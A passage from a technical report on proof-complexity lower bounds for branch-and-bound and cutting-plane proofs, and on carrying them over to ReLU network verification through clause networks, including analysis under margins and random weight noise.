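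The translation keeps the size quasi-polynomial but does not preserve the depth. *Truly Supercritical Trade-offs for Resolution, Cutting Planes, Monotone Circuits, and Weisfeiler-Leman* notes that every cutting-plane proof of a Tseitin formula on n variables has a chain of dependent steps of length proportional to n. Fleming and colleagues, in their work on branch and cut, extended the short proofs to every unsatisfiable system of linear equations over a finite field. If a formula F encodes m such equations, it has a cutting-plane proof of size |F|^(O(log m)). They contrast this with certain systems of equations over the real numbers, which require exponential-size cutting-plane proofs.

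Resolution over parities, whose clauses may contain equations modulo 2, refutes Tseitin formulas by adding the equations. Conneryd reports that Braun proved in 2026, with AI assistance, that this system needs exponentially long proofs for a binary version of the pigeonhole principle.

### General disjunctions and counting constraints

Trees with general disjunctions have short proofs for pigeonholes, Jeroslow's equation and, up to a quasi-polynomial factor, Tseitin formulas. Beame and colleagues asked whether any problem requires large trees of this kind. Dadush and Tiwari answered with the cross-polytope, the part of the n-dimensional unit cube that satisfies

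$$\sum_{i \in J} x_i + \sum_{i \notin J} (1 - x_i) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}$$

for every set J of coordinates. For n = 2 it is a square with its four corners cut off. In general, each of the 2ⁿ inequalities removes one corner of the cube, so no integer point remains, but the centre does.

The proof counts the inequalities used at each leaf. As we saw for leaf certificates, a leaf needs at most n + 1 inequalities for its contradiction. At least one comes from the branchings, since the cross-polytope itself is not empty, so at most n are original inequalities. If the tree had fewer than 2ⁿ/n leaves, some original inequality would never be used, and the tree would still be a valid proof without it. That is impossible, because removing that inequality lets an integer point back in. So the tree has at least 2ⁿ/n leaves, or 52,429 for n = 20.

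Dey and colleagues raise the bound to 2ⁿ with the midpoint argument we used for the cancelling pairs. The midpoint of two corners has a coordinate equal to 1/2, so it satisfies every inequality of the cross-polytope. They also prove that an exponential bound still holds when random noise is added to the coefficients.

These bounds are weak because the problem statement itself contains 2ⁿ inequalities, so the tree is hardly larger than the statement. The counting argument never gives a bound greater than the number of constraints.

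Dey and colleagues obtain exponential bounds for more familiar problems, though with the same weakness:

- In their packing problem, any k of n variables may add up to at most k − 1, with k ≤ n/2. Proving that at most k − 1 variables can equal 1 takes at least (2/n)(C(n, k) + 1) − 1 nodes. For n = 20 and k = 10 this is 18,475. Replacing each variable x by 1 − x turns the problem into a covering problem with an equally strong bound.
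- For the travelling-salesman problem with n cities and a suitable choice of costs, the tree has size at least 2^(n/16 − 2). A map with integer coefficients places a cross-polytope of dimension about n/8 inside the relaxed problem, and every branching on the tours corresponds to a valid branching on the cross-polytope. The bound is trivial up to 32 cities and reaches 262,144 for 320.

### Hard problems with short descriptions

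Allowing continuous variables removes this weakness. *Lower bound on size of branch-and-bound trees for solving lot-sizing problem* (Dey and Shah, 2021) considers a factory that must meet a demand of one unit in each of n periods and can produce goods early and store them. Starting production in a period costs 1, and each unit made in period j costs a further n − j + 1. The quantities are continuous, a 0/1 variable records whether each period has any production, and the number of constraints is proportional to n. Every branch-and-bound tree for this problem has at least 2^(n/2 − 1) leaves, even with general disjunctions.

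For odd n, there are 2^((n−1)/2) production plans that switch on every odd period and any subset of the even periods. If two of these plans reach the same leaf, so does their midpoint, in which some even period is half on. The relaxation lets this period produce its unit for half the starting cost, so the total falls below the true optimum and the leaf cannot close. Each plan therefore needs its own leaf, which gives at least 2^20 = 1,048,576 leaves for n = 41. Dynamic programming, which solves the problem period by period and stores intermediate results, needs only on the order of n log n steps.

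Gläser and Pfetsch proved the first such bound for programs with only integer variables, again using the clique-colouring program. Fleming and colleagues' translation of trees into cuts had already given a bound for trees with small coefficients, and Gläser and Pfetsch removed that restriction.

Their proof is another form of interpolation. Once we fix the graph, the colouring and clique halves share no variables. Gläser and Pfetsch turn a tree that refutes both halves together into a tree of the same shape that refutes one half alone. Only the thresholds in the branchings change, and a monotone real circuit can find suitable ones by binary search. Dadush and Tiwari's bound on the coefficients keeps the number of possible thresholds small enough for this search. The resulting circuit is at most quasi-polynomially larger than the tree, so Pudlák's circuit bound applies.

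Every tree therefore has size at least 2^(Ω(n^(1/6−ε))) for n variables, or 2^(Ω(L^(1/12−ε))) for a program whose description has length L. The same method gives a lower bound of 2^(n^Ω(1)) for random formulas with clauses of logarithmic width. Because these trees can simulate Chvátal–Gomory cuts, both bounds also hold for solvers that combine such cuts with branching.

In the table, n is the number of variables unless the row says otherwise, and "quasi-polynomial" refers to proof size.

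| Proof system | Hard family | Lower bound on size | Method | Limits of the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | Pigeonholes, n holes | 2^(n/20) | Scores and long clauses | Cutting planes need only polynomial size |
| Resolution | Random 3-CNFs | 2^(Ω(n)) | Width | Open for cutting planes |
| Resolution | Tseitin formulas on well-connected graphs | Exponential | Parity | Quasi-polynomial with cutting planes |
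| Single-variable branching | Jeroslow's equation | C(n + 1, (n + 1)/2) leaves | Counting fixed variables | Two leaves with a general disjunction |
| Cutting planes | Clique-colouring | 2^(Ω(n^(1/6−ε))) | Interpolation | Semidefinite programming separates the graphs |
| Cutting planes | Random formulas, clause width about log n | 2^(n^Ω(1)) | Interpolation | Open for constant width |
| General disjunctions | Cross-polytope | 2ⁿ leaves | Midpoints | 2ⁿ constraints |
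| General disjunctions | Packing and covering | (2/n)(C(n, k) + 1) − 1 nodes | Counting constraints | More than C(n, k) constraints |
| General disjunctions | Travelling salesman, n cities | 2^(n/16 − 2) | Embedded cross-polytope | Exponentially many constraints |
| General disjunctions | Lot-sizing, n periods | 2^(n/2 − 1) leaves | Midpoints | Dynamic programming is fast |
| General disjunctions | Clique-colouring | 2^(Ω(n^(1/6−ε))) | Interpolation | Semidefinite programming separates the graphs |
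| General disjunctions | Random formulas, clause width about log n | 2^(n^Ω(1)) | Interpolation | Does not cover constant width |

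## Do these lower bounds hold for ReLU networks?

The problems in the previous section have Boolean or integer variables, while a ReLU network has real inputs. Because verification is coNP-complete, we can turn any Boolean formula into a network and a property that holds exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. But the lower bounds may not carry over to the network, because a verifier might have a short proof that uses real arithmetic in a way no resolution proof can simulate.

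Such translations normally carry over conditional hardness. For example, Froese and colleagues consider whether a layer of m ReLUs with d inputs ever maps two different inputs to the same output. No algorithm can decide this in time 2^(o(m+d)) unless the exponential time hypothesis fails.

To carry over an unconditional bound on proof size, we need a network that lets us translate the verifier's proof back into a proof about the formula. Soltanalian's clause network allows this. It comes from an unreviewed technical report of July 2026, which acknowledges substantial use of language models and contains no bound on proof size. We developed the transfer argument in this section, including all its variants, for this report.

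### One clause, four neurons

Take a formula with n variables and m clauses, each containing three different variables. The network has one input xᵢ between 0 and 1 for each variable. The literal "xᵢ" has the value xᵢ, and the literal "not xᵢ" has the value 1 − xᵢ. For a clause whose literals have the values v₁, v₂ and v₃, the network has three literal units and one clause unit:

$$h_j = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(v_j - \tfrac12\bigr), \qquad r = \mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\frac{v_1+v_2+v_3-1}{3}\Bigr).$$

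The clause contributes (2/3)(h₁ + h₂ + h₃) − r, and the output y is the sum of all contributions. The network therefore has 4m neurons in a single hidden layer. Each neuron has at most three inputs, and all weights lie between −1 and 1.

When the inputs are 0 or 1, a true literal gives hⱼ = 1/2 and a false one gives 0:

| True literals in the clause | From the literal units | Clause unit | Contribution |
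|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The clause unit removes the surplus from extra true literals, so the output is one third of the number of satisfied clauses. Soltanalian's identity extends this to fractional inputs:

$$\max_{x \in [0,1]^n} y = \frac{m - u}{3},$$

where u is the smallest number of clauses that an assignment can violate. Soltanalian proves it by summing over all literal occurrences in the formula. A shorter proof looks at one clause at a time.

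We round every input to 0 or 1, with 1/2 going up, and let d be the total distance that the three literal values of a clause move. If all three literals round to 0, their units output 0, so the clause contributes at most 0. If k ≥ 1 literals round to 1, let d₁ be the part of d that comes from them. The literal units then output a total of (k − 2d₁)/3. The three values add up to k − d₁ + (d − d₁), so the clause unit outputs at least (k − 2d₁ + d − 1)/3. The difference is at most (1 − d)/3, which is at most 1/3, the clause's contribution at the rounded input. So no clause contributes more at a fractional input than at the rounded one.

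Soltanalian also tested the identity on 18 random formulas with up to 47 clauses. An exact mixed-integer solver found the maximum of each network, and these maxima agreed with the identity to within 10⁻¹⁴.

### The relaxation satisfies every clause by half

The triangle relaxation is much looser. The input of a literal unit ranges from −1/2 to 1/2, so the sloping side of its triangle is simply hⱼ ≤ vⱼ/2. Choose any fractional x with v₁ + v₂ + v₃ ≥ 1 in every clause. These are the clause inequalities, the usual way to write a formula as an integer program. Set every literal unit to vⱼ/2 and every clause unit to its true output, (v₁ + v₂ + v₃ − 1)/3. Each clause then contributes

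$$\frac{2}{3}\cdot\frac{v_1+v_2+v_3}{2} - \frac{v_1+v_2+v_3-1}{3} = \frac13,$$

so y = m/3, as if every clause were satisfied. We call this a relaxed point. The input with all coordinates equal to 1/2 always gives one, because each clause then has the sum 3/2. The relaxation cannot go higher, since hⱼ ≤ vⱼ/2 and r ≥ (v₁ + v₂ + v₃ − 1)/3 limit every contribution to 1/3.

The gap appears in a small unsatisfiable formula with three variables a, b and c and all eight clauses that contain each variable once, negated or not. Every assignment violates exactly one clause, so the 32-neuron network's maximum output is 7/3. The property y ≤ 2.5 therefore holds, but the relaxation at the root allows y = 8/3 and so cannot prove it. The real output at the centre of the box is −4/3, because all literal units are 0 there and each of the eight clause units subtracts 1/6.

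Fixing a as true does not improve the bound, because the relaxed point for (1, 1/2, 1/2) remains. If we also fix b as true, only the units for c and ¬c can still be positive in the clauses (¬a ∨ ¬b ∨ c) and (¬a ∨ ¬b ∨ ¬c). Together these two clauses contribute at most c/3 + (1 − c)/3 = 1/3. The other six contribute at most 2, so the bound falls to 7/3 and the leaf closes. The remaining combinations of a and b are symmetric, so the tree has four leaves.

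### From a branch-and-bound tree to a resolution refutation

Suppose the formula is unsatisfiable and the property is y ≤ t, where t = m/3 − 1/6. The property then holds with a margin of at least 1/6. Consider any tree that proves it by splitting neurons. For now, we assume that the verifier computes neuron bounds using only the box and the phases of literal units.

1. **Remove the splits on clause units.** Wherever the tree splits a clause unit, keep only the active child. An active clause unit means v₁ + v₂ + v₃ ≥ 1, which every relaxed point satisfies anyway. Removing the inactive child can only make the tree smaller.
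2. **Read the other splits as decisions about variables.** If the unit for literal v is active, then v ≥ 1/2 and h = v − 1/2. A relaxed point has h = v/2, which satisfies this equation when v = 1. If the unit is inactive, then h = 0, which fits v = 0. So a split on a literal unit sets its variable to true in one child and to false in the other.
3. **Examine a leaf.** Suppose some fractional x agrees with the decisions at a leaf and satisfies all clause inequalities. Its relaxed point then meets every constraint of the leaf and has y = m/3, which is above t, so the leaf could not close. In every leaf that closes, the decisions and the clause inequalities must therefore contradict each other.
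4. **Turn the contradiction into logic.** Unit propagation looks for a clause with all literals but one false, sets the last literal to true, and repeats. If it never makes a clause false, every clause ends up with a true literal or at least two undecided ones. Setting the undecided variables to 1/2 then satisfies all clause inequalities. So if they cannot be satisfied, unit propagation must find a clause whose literals are all false.
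5. **Extend the tree.** Write each propagation step as a split. On the wrong side a clause is false and the branch ends, and on the other side the propagation continues. This takes at most n splits, so each old leaf becomes at most n + 1 leaves.

Every leaf of the finished tree makes some clause false, so the tree is a tree-like resolution refutation. If the smallest such refutation has S leaves, every branch-and-bound tree therefore has at least S/(n + 1) leaves.

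In the eight-clause example, unit propagation finds a contradiction only once two variables are fixed. Every path of the tree therefore contains at least two splits on literal units, so the smallest tree has four leaves.

Conversely, a tree-like refutation becomes a branch-and-bound tree if we split on a literal unit wherever the refutation branches on a variable. At each leaf, some clause has three inactive literal units and contributes at most 0. The other clauses contribute at most 1/3 each, so the bound is (m − 1)/3 and the leaf closes. On clause networks, the smallest branch-and-bound tree with triangles therefore has between S/(n + 1) and S leaves, which matches tree-like resolution up to a factor of n + 1.

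A random 3-CNF with six clauses per variable is almost certainly unsatisfiable, and its resolution refutations almost certainly have size 2^(Ω(n)). Its clause network has 24n neurons, and every branch-and-bound tree for it has 2^(Ω(n)) leaves, because the translation loses only a factor of n + 1. With 1,000 variables, that factor is 1,001, or about 2^10. The number of leaves is therefore exponential in the number of neurons, without any assumption about NP or coNP. This also bears on running time, since the number of subproblems is often a good approximation of the total time a verifier spends on bounding, as Ferrari and colleagues note.

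The argument also works for formulas that are not random and for clauses of any length. If we give literal units weight 2 and use ReLU(sum of literal values − 1) as the clause unit, every satisfied clause contributes exactly 1, and we can take t = m − 1/2. Pigeonhole clauses and Tseitin formulas therefore also give ReLU networks that require exponentially large trees.

### Splitting inputs instead of neurons

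We saw earlier that input splits can be exponentially better than neuron splits, or exponentially worse. On clause networks neither has such an advantage.

Suppose the tree cuts x₁ at 0.3. We read the child containing x₁ = 0 as the decision "x₁ is false" and the child containing x₁ = 1 as the decision "x₁ is true". If the tree later cuts x₁ again, we keep only the part that contains the decided value. At each remaining leaf, every variable either has a decided value of 0 or 1 that lies in the leaf's box, or still ranges over the whole interval from 0 to 1.

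A relaxed point with the decided values satisfies every constraint of the leaf. At v = 0 or v = 1, the value h = v/2 is the neuron's actual output, which every valid relaxation allows, however narrow the box. The triangles for undecided variables have not changed. Steps 3 to 5 apply as before, so the bound of S/(n + 1) leaves holds for input splitting.

The lower bound also holds for trees that mix neuron splits and input splits, because each split of either kind decides one variable. Mixing therefore does not help with clause networks, although it made four leaves enough for the combined network, which was hard for each kind of split alone.

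### Relaxing a clause's neurons jointly

A joint relaxation settled the cancelling pairs at the root with the equation ReLU(s) − ReLU(−s) = s. Clause networks also contain such pairs, since the units for xᵢ and "not xᵢ" have opposite inputs. But the relaxed point already satisfies the equation, because the two outputs are xᵢ/2 and (1 − xᵢ)/2, and their difference is xᵢ − 1/2, which equals s.

An even stronger relaxation takes the convex hull of all values that a clause's three inputs and four neuron outputs can take together. It implies the triangle constraints for these neurons, the hulls of Tjandraatmadja and colleagues, and every other linear inequality that holds for the clause by itself. The relaxed point still satisfies this stronger relaxation.

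The clause inequality cuts one corner, (0, 0, 0), off the cube of literal values. The clause is false at that corner and true at the other seven. Every fractional point the inequality allows is a weighted average of these seven corners. At each of the seven, the neurons' actual outputs are vⱼ/2 and (v₁ + v₂ + v₃ − 1)/3. Since these expressions are linear, the relaxed point is the same weighted average of seven actual behaviours of the clause's neurons, so it lies in their convex hull.

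Decisions don't change this, because fixing some literal values at 0 or 1 selects a face of the cut cube, and every corner of a face is also a corner of the cut cube. So every branch-and-bound tree with these joint relaxations still has at least S/(n + 1) leaves.

This no longer holds if the relaxation covers several clauses at once. The clauses (a ∨ b ∨ c) and (a ∨ b ∨ ¬c) together imply (a ∨ b), so every point in their joint hull satisfies a + b ≥ 1. The separate hulls both allow a = b = 1/4 and c = 1/2, which violates this inequality. If the relaxation uses the joint hull of the whole hidden layer, it is exact and needs no splits. Multi-neuron verifiers such as MN-BaB may group neurons from different clauses, so the bound applies to them only if each group stays within one clause.

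### Learning clauses over phases

A bound for trees does not apply to a verifier that reuses learned clauses. PICID and the method of Elsaleh and colleagues learn clauses of the form "not all of these neurons have these phases".

We translate such a proof by replacing "this literal unit is active" with the literal itself and "this clause unit is active" with "true". Each lemma from linear arithmetic excludes a combination of phases that the relaxation has refuted. There are two cases.

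- If the combination contains an inactive clause unit, the translated lemma is true and we can delete it.
- Otherwise, the combination consists of decisions about variables and of active clause units. By step 4 above, unit propagation from these decisions finds a contradiction. Resolving the clauses it used, in reverse order, derives the translated lemma or a shorter clause in at most n steps.

The verifier's resolution steps remain resolution steps, though some become unnecessary. A proof with L lemmas and R resolution steps thus becomes an ordinary resolution refutation with at most nL + R steps. For random 3-CNFs, every such refutation has exponential size, even if it reuses clauses, so clause learning over phases also needs 2^(Ω(n)) steps. The translation also permits atoms xᵢ ≥ c, which we treat like input cuts.

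The cuts that Zhou and colleagues infer from closed subproblems are clauses of the same kind, written as inequalities over 0/1 phase variables. BICCOS adds them to the relaxation, where a linear program can combine many of them at once, but this yields nothing that unit propagation missed. Once unit propagation has finished, every original or learned clause without a true literal has at least two undecided ones, so setting all undecided variables to 1/2 satisfies every clause. The bound of 2^(Ω(n)) applies to branch-and-bound with these inferred cuts, but not to the version of BICCOS that also uses general cuts from an integer programming solver.

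### Cutting planes and general disjunctions

General cuts and disjunctions can contain any integer combination of phase variables, so they need a different translation. In the mixed-integer encoding, a literal unit has a phase variable δ and the bounds −1/2 and 1/2. We extend the relaxed point by setting δ = v for every literal unit and δ = 1 for every clause unit. The two upper inequalities for the literal unit then become

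$$h \le \tfrac12\,\delta = \tfrac12 v, \qquad h \le \bigl(v - \tfrac12\bigr) + \tfrac12(1-\delta) = \tfrac12 v,$$

and h = v/2 satisfies both. For the clause unit, δ = 1 requires r to equal the unit's input and that input to be non-negative, as it is at every relaxed point.

Suppose a tree branches on disjunctions such as "δ₁ + δ₂ − δ₃ is at most 0, or at least 1". Replacing each δ by xᵢ, 1 − xᵢ or 1 turns this into a disjunction about the formula's variables, again with integer coefficients. No leaf of the new tree can allow a fractional x that satisfies all clause inequalities, because x would extend to a relaxed point that satisfies the original leaf with y above t. Every leaf therefore closes, and the new tree is a proof for the formula's integer program with the same number of leaves.

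We can translate Chvátal–Gomory cuts in the same way, by making the same replacement in each line of the proof. Split cuts need more care, because a cut in real variables gave the cancelling pairs a short proof when general disjunctions could not. On a clause network, every real variable of the extended relaxed point is a linear function of x, so a split cut on neuron outputs becomes a split cut on the formula's variables alone, which are all integers. A tree can simulate such a cut with two extra leaves. This agrees with a remark by Gläser and Pfetsch that, for pure integer programs, trees with general disjunctions are as strong as branch-and-cut with split cuts.

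We still need formulas that are hard for these stronger systems. Pigeonhole clauses are not, because their short cutting-plane proofs carry over to the network. To show this, we use the version in which each satisfied clause contributes 1 and each literal has one shared unit. If y ≥ m − 1/2, the clauses' total contribution is at most 1/2 below its maximum, so each clause contributes at least 1/2. Since 2h ≤ δ, the phase variables of a clause's literals add up to at least 1/2, and rounding up gives at least 1. Similarly, the phase variables for xᵢ and "not xᵢ" add up to at most 3/2, and rounding down gives at most 1. These cuts give all the clause inequalities, with phase variables in place of the formula's variables, and the short counting proof can continue from there. On the pigeonhole network, proofs with Chvátal–Gomory cuts are therefore exponentially shorter than proofs by branch-and-bound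 with triangles or by clause learning over phases.

Random 3-CNFs don't work here either, because nobody has ruled out short cutting-plane proofs for them. The known bound requires clauses of width k ≥ c log₂ n for some constant c > 1, so we replace 3 with k in the network construction. Literal units get the weight 2/k, the clause unit becomes ReLU((sum of literal values − 1)/k), and a satisfied clause contributes 1/k. For unsatisfiable random formulas of this kind, Gläser and Pfetsch's theorem gives a lower bound of 2^(n^Ω(1)) leaves with high probability, and our translation carries the same bound over to the network.

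These networks are much larger for the same number of inputs. A random formula with clauses of width k is almost certainly unsatisfiable if it has more than 2ᵏ ln 2 clauses per variable, though fewer may be enough. With 1,000 variables, this is about 1.4 million clauses of width 11, compared with about 5,550 of width 3. The number of neurons is still polynomial in n, so the bound remains larger than any polynomial in the size of the network.

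### Recomputing neuron bounds

So far we have assumed that neuron bounds come only from the box, the input cuts and the phases of literal units. Real verifiers use more information. *Fast and Complete* (2020) notes that the linear program for a subproblem needs lower and upper bounds on every neuron in that subproblem. *Learning to Split* (2025) describes how verifiers tighten these bounds for the current subproblem.

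Such tightening can invalidate the simple argument. If the clause units for (a ∨ b) and (a ∨ ¬b) are active, then a + b ≥ 1 and a + (1 − b) ≥ 1. Adding these inequalities gives a ≥ 1/2, so the verifier can conclude that the unit for a is active. That unit's output at a = 1/2 must then be 0, but the relaxed point requires an output of 1/4. The assumed violation can also tighten bounds, as it did for the cancelling pairs.

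We can repair the argument by slightly extending the resolution proof at each leaf. For every undecided variable, we test both values with unit propagation. If one value leads to a contradiction, we fix the variable to the other value, and we repeat this until no more variables can be fixed. In the example, setting a to false forces b to be both true and false, so we fix a to true.

If this procedure ends without refuting the leaf, then for each undecided variable xᵢ there are relaxed points with xᵢ = 0 and others with xᵢ = 1. These points satisfy the active clause units and, since y = m/3, the assumed violation. No bound that follows from the relaxation can exclude them, so the interval for xᵢ still runs from 0 to 1 and the triangles of its literal units have not shrunk. The relaxed points therefore remain feasible after every round of tightening, and the leaf cannot close.

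If a leaf closes, the procedure must refute it. The procedure fixes at most n variables, and each failed test takes at most n propagation steps, so one leaf of the verifier's tree becomes at most about n²/2 leaves. The lower bounds remain exponential, even for verifiers that use the negated property to tighten bounds or clip the input box. For general disjunctions, each failed test is a single leaf that linear programming closes, so the procedure multiplies the number of leaves by at most n + 1.

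| Proof format | Formula behind the network | Smallest proof | Loss with simple bounds | Loss with recomputed bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron splits, input splits or both | Random 3-CNF | 2^(Ω(n)) leaves | n + 1 | about n²/2 |
| The same, with each clause's neurons relaxed jointly | Random 3-CNF | 2^(Ω(n)) leaves | n + 1 | about n²/2 |
| Clause learning over phases | Random 3-CNF | 2^(Ω(n)) steps | n steps per lemma | about n²/2 steps per lemma |
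| General disjunctions | Random, clause width c log₂ n | 2^(n^Ω(1)) leaves | none | n + 1 |

The same approach cannot remove the remaining assumption, which limits the statements a proof may contain. The bound for clause learning assumes that every atom is either a neuron's phase or a threshold on a single input. A solver that may introduce atoms about several neurons, as Res\*(T) allows, could define new variables for combinations of literals. Resolution with such definitions has short proofs of the pigeonhole principle, and no one has proved an exponential lower bound for this system on any family of formulas.

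## Do random noise or larger margins make the hard networks easy?

The networks with exponential lower bounds have round weights and exact cancellations that training is unlikely to produce. Some are hard only because the margin is thin. For example, an input-splitting tree needs more than 1/ε leaves to prove y < ε for the two-input network whose output is always 0, and this number is large only if ε is tiny. A comfortable margin and slightly random weights might therefore seem to guarantee a small tree. Soltanalian considers a similar explanation, that hard instances depend on exact algebraic alignments that generic noise would destroy.

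### Margins that grow with the network

The clause network for a formula with m clauses has a maximum output of (m − u)/3, where u is the smallest number of clauses that an assignment can violate. In an open leaf, however, the relaxation still allows an output of m/3. The transfer argument used a margin of 1/6, but it works for every threshold below m/3, so the margin can be anything below u/3.

An assignment violates a random clause with three literals with probability 1/8. The average assignment violates m/8 clauses, so u can never exceed m/8. Random formulas with many clauses come close to this limit. For a fixed assignment, the probability of violating at most qm/8 clauses is at most exp(−(m/8)(1 − q + q ln q)). There are 2ⁿ assignments, so for large n almost certainly none of them does this well if the number of clauses per variable is at least

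$$\frac{8 \ln 2}{1 - q + q \ln q}.$$

Achlioptas, Naor and Peres, in *On the Maximum Satisfiability of Random Formulas*, prove the corresponding bound for clauses of any length and show that it is nearly exact when clauses are long. The table applies it to clause networks. (The calculations in this subsection and the next are made here and not taken from a publication.)

| Clauses per variable | Neurons per input | Share of clauses that every assignment violates, at least | Available margin with 1,000 inputs |
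|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 24 | 0.18% | 3.6 |
| 37 | 148 | 6.25% | 771 |
| 259 | 1,036 | 10% | 8,633 |
| 1,072 | 4,288 | 11.25% | 40,200 |

For very dense formulas, the true maximum is close to 7m/24, while every open leaf has the relaxed value 8m/24. Dividing the output by m therefore gives an available margin close to 1/24, regardless of the network's size. The smallest tree still has 2^(Ω(n)) leaves for every fixed number of clauses per variable.

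On a clause network, the exponential bound holds for every threshold below 8m/24. At 8m/24, the margin covers the entire relaxation error at the root, so the root closes without a split. The tree therefore does not shrink gradually to nothing as the threshold rises. The cancelling pairs behave differently, because each extra unit of margin lets a leaf close with two more pairs undecided.

A larger margin reduces the constant in the exponent. Beame, Karp, Pitassi and colleagues showed that the exponent for plain backtracking on random 3-CNFs is inversely proportional to the number of clauses per variable. A backtracking refutation becomes a branch-and-bound tree for the clause network with the threshold (m − 1)/3, so the exponent in an upper bound on the smallest tree's size falls at the same rate. Going from 37 to 1,072 clauses per variable divides this exponent by about 29.

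Much tighter relaxations also miss the gap. *The Lasserre Hierarchy in Almost Diagonal Form* (2013) cites results by Grigoriev, rediscovered by Schoenebeck, showing that the sum-of-squares hierarchy, a sequence of increasingly tight relaxations, does not solve random 3-SAT instances even after a number of rounds proportional to n. More expressive clauses do not necessarily help either. Carenini's *Random 3-CNF Formulas Are Hard for k-DNF Resolution* proves exponential lower bounds, at every constant density above 5.55 clauses per variable, for a version of resolution whose lines may contain conjunctions of up to about √(log n) literals.

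### Noise on the cancelling pairs

The cancelling-pair network, whose output is always 0, shows why noise and margins have to be considered together. If every weight and bias moves by at most 0.01, one pair can contribute as much as 0.04 instead of 0. If seven pairs each contribute that much, the original property y < 1/4 becomes false and can no longer be proved.

With the property y < n/4, the answer survives, since the output stays below 0.041n. The tree remains large too:

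- If a leaf fixes neither neuron of a pair, we set that input to 0. The triangle relaxation then allows the pair to contribute at least 0.475, compared with 0.5 without noise.
- For every other pair, we set the input to 1/2 or −1/2, whichever fits the leaf's decisions. With the neurons' real outputs, the pair contributes at least −0.026.

A leaf with k undecided pairs can therefore close only if 0.475k − 0.026(n − k) < n/4, which requires k < 0.551n. As before, such a leaf contains at most 2ᵏ of the 2ⁿ inputs whose coordinates are all 1/2 or −1/2. For n = 100, every neuron-splitting tree has at least 2⁴⁵ leaves, compared with 2⁵¹ without noise. A joint relaxation of each pair still makes splitting unnecessary, so this example applies only to relaxations that treat neurons separately.

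### Hardness under random noise

Smoothed analysis is the standard way to study whether noise makes a problem easy. An adversary chooses an instance, random noise perturbs its numbers, and we average an algorithm's running time over the noise. The algorithm counts as fast only if this average is small for every instance. Spielman and Teng used smoothed analysis to explain why the simplex method is fast in practice even though it is slow in the worst case.

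Soltanalian applies it to exact ReLU verification by adding independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each weight and bias. Each noisy value is then rounded to a multiple of 2^(−B), where B is the bit length of the network's numbers, and clipped to between −2 and 2. The input box and the threshold stay fixed.

By the theorem, NP would be contained in BPP if one verifier were always correct and ran in expected time polynomial in the network's size, B and 1/σ for every original network. BPP is the class of problems that randomised algorithms can solve in polynomial time with an error probability of at most 1/3, and most researchers consider this containment unlikely. The theorem holds even for σ = 2^(−11), or about 0.0005, and for networks with one hidden layer, at most three inputs per neuron and original coefficients between −1 and 1.

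The proof turns a fast verifier into a fast algorithm for satisfiability.

1. **Create a large margin.** A theorem by Håstad says that it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas from formulas in which every assignment violates at least a tenth of the clauses. The clause network's maximum is 20m/60 in the first case and at most 18m/60 in the second. The threshold 19m/60 leaves a margin of m/60 on both sides.
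2. **Bound the effect of the noise.** Changing a coefficient by some amount shifts the output by at most a fixed multiple of that amount, anywhere in the box. For m ≥ 64, these multiples add up to at most 23m. At σ = 2^(−11), the resulting bound on the shift averages at most 0.009m before rounding, and less than 0.015m with a generous allowance for rounding. The margin is about 0.0167m.
3. **Use concentration.** The bound on the shift is a sum of many independent terms, so it rarely lies far above its average. The noise leaves the correct answer unchanged with probability at least 1 − e^(−m/8).
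4. **Run the verifier.** The algorithm builds the network, samples the noise and stops the verifier after 100 times its expected running time. The probabilities of a changed answer, a timeout and an error in sampling the noise add up to less than 1/3.

The margin must grow with the network because the total effect of the noise does. Soltanalian illustrates this with copies of the 32-neuron network for all eight clauses on three variables. With q unsatisfiable copies, the margin is q/6. In a second version, only one copy is unsatisfiable, so the margin stays at 1/6. For both versions, Soltanalian found the noise level at which the bound from step 2 guarantees the answer in half of all trials. As the number of copies rose from 1 to 128, this level fell from 0.00115 to 0.00113 with the growing margin and to 0.0000085 with the fixed one.

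Another experiment computed the maximum of perturbed networks directly. A network with three inputs and one hidden layer reaches its maximum where three planes meet, each a phase boundary or a side of the box, so the program tried all 8,436 triples of planes. It did this for 300 satisfiable and 300 unsatisfiable blocks at each of ten noise levels, then combined the results into larger networks. At σ = 0.042, about 86 times the level in the theorem, the answer stayed the same in 69.5% of trials with one block and in 99.1% with 128 blocks. At σ = 0.063, the noise shifted the maximum systematically in one direction, and adding blocks no longer brought the rate close to 100%.

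These experiments measure whether the answer changes, not how long verification takes. The theorem concerns verification time, but only for the worst original network, and Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard. The theorem also does not rule out fast algorithms for networks with few inputs, few unstable neurons or margins that result from training.

The noise also affects only existing connections. In a fully connected layer, it would act on the zero weights too, so each neuron would receive noise from all n inputs instead of three. The bound on the total shift would then grow like mn, and a margin of m/60 would be too small for the proof at a fixed noise level.

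Letting an adversary choose the noise makes the problem even harder. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* studies whether there are an input and a choice of weights within small intervals that together lead to a violation. This is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations has a real solution, even if every neuron just outputs its weighted sum. Verifying such networks with fixed weights takes polynomial time.

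### Tree size under random noise

Soltanalian's theorem gives no lower bound on proof size. It would remain true if every safe network had a short proof that was hard to find. However, its estimate of the noise also yields an unconditional bound for trees that split inputs. (This argument is made here and does not come from a publication.)

If a random formula has 259 clauses per variable, then almost certainly every assignment violates at least a tenth of the clauses. Its clause network here has the threshold 19m/60 and noise of size 2^(−11). If a variable is undecided in a leaf, the upper side of a literal unit's triangle joins the unit's real outputs at 0 and at 1. The noise moves the points on this side no more than it moves the outputs at the two ends. All other neurons can keep their real outputs at the relaxed point. The bound from step 2 therefore applies to relaxed points as well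 as real outputs.

With probability at least 1 − e^(−m/8), both shifts are smaller than m/60. The true maximum then stays below 19m/60, so the property holds. Every relaxed point stays above 19m/60, so its leaf cannot close. The translation into resolution works as it did without noise, and every input-splitting tree has 2^(Ω(n)) leaves. The proof relies on the verifier computing neuron bounds from the box alone, but not on any assumption about NP or BPP.

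The same argument does not cover splits on clause units. When a clause has one true and two false literals, its unit's input is exactly 0 without noise, so noise can push the unit into either phase. We can then no longer discard the inactive child, as we did in the noise-free argument.

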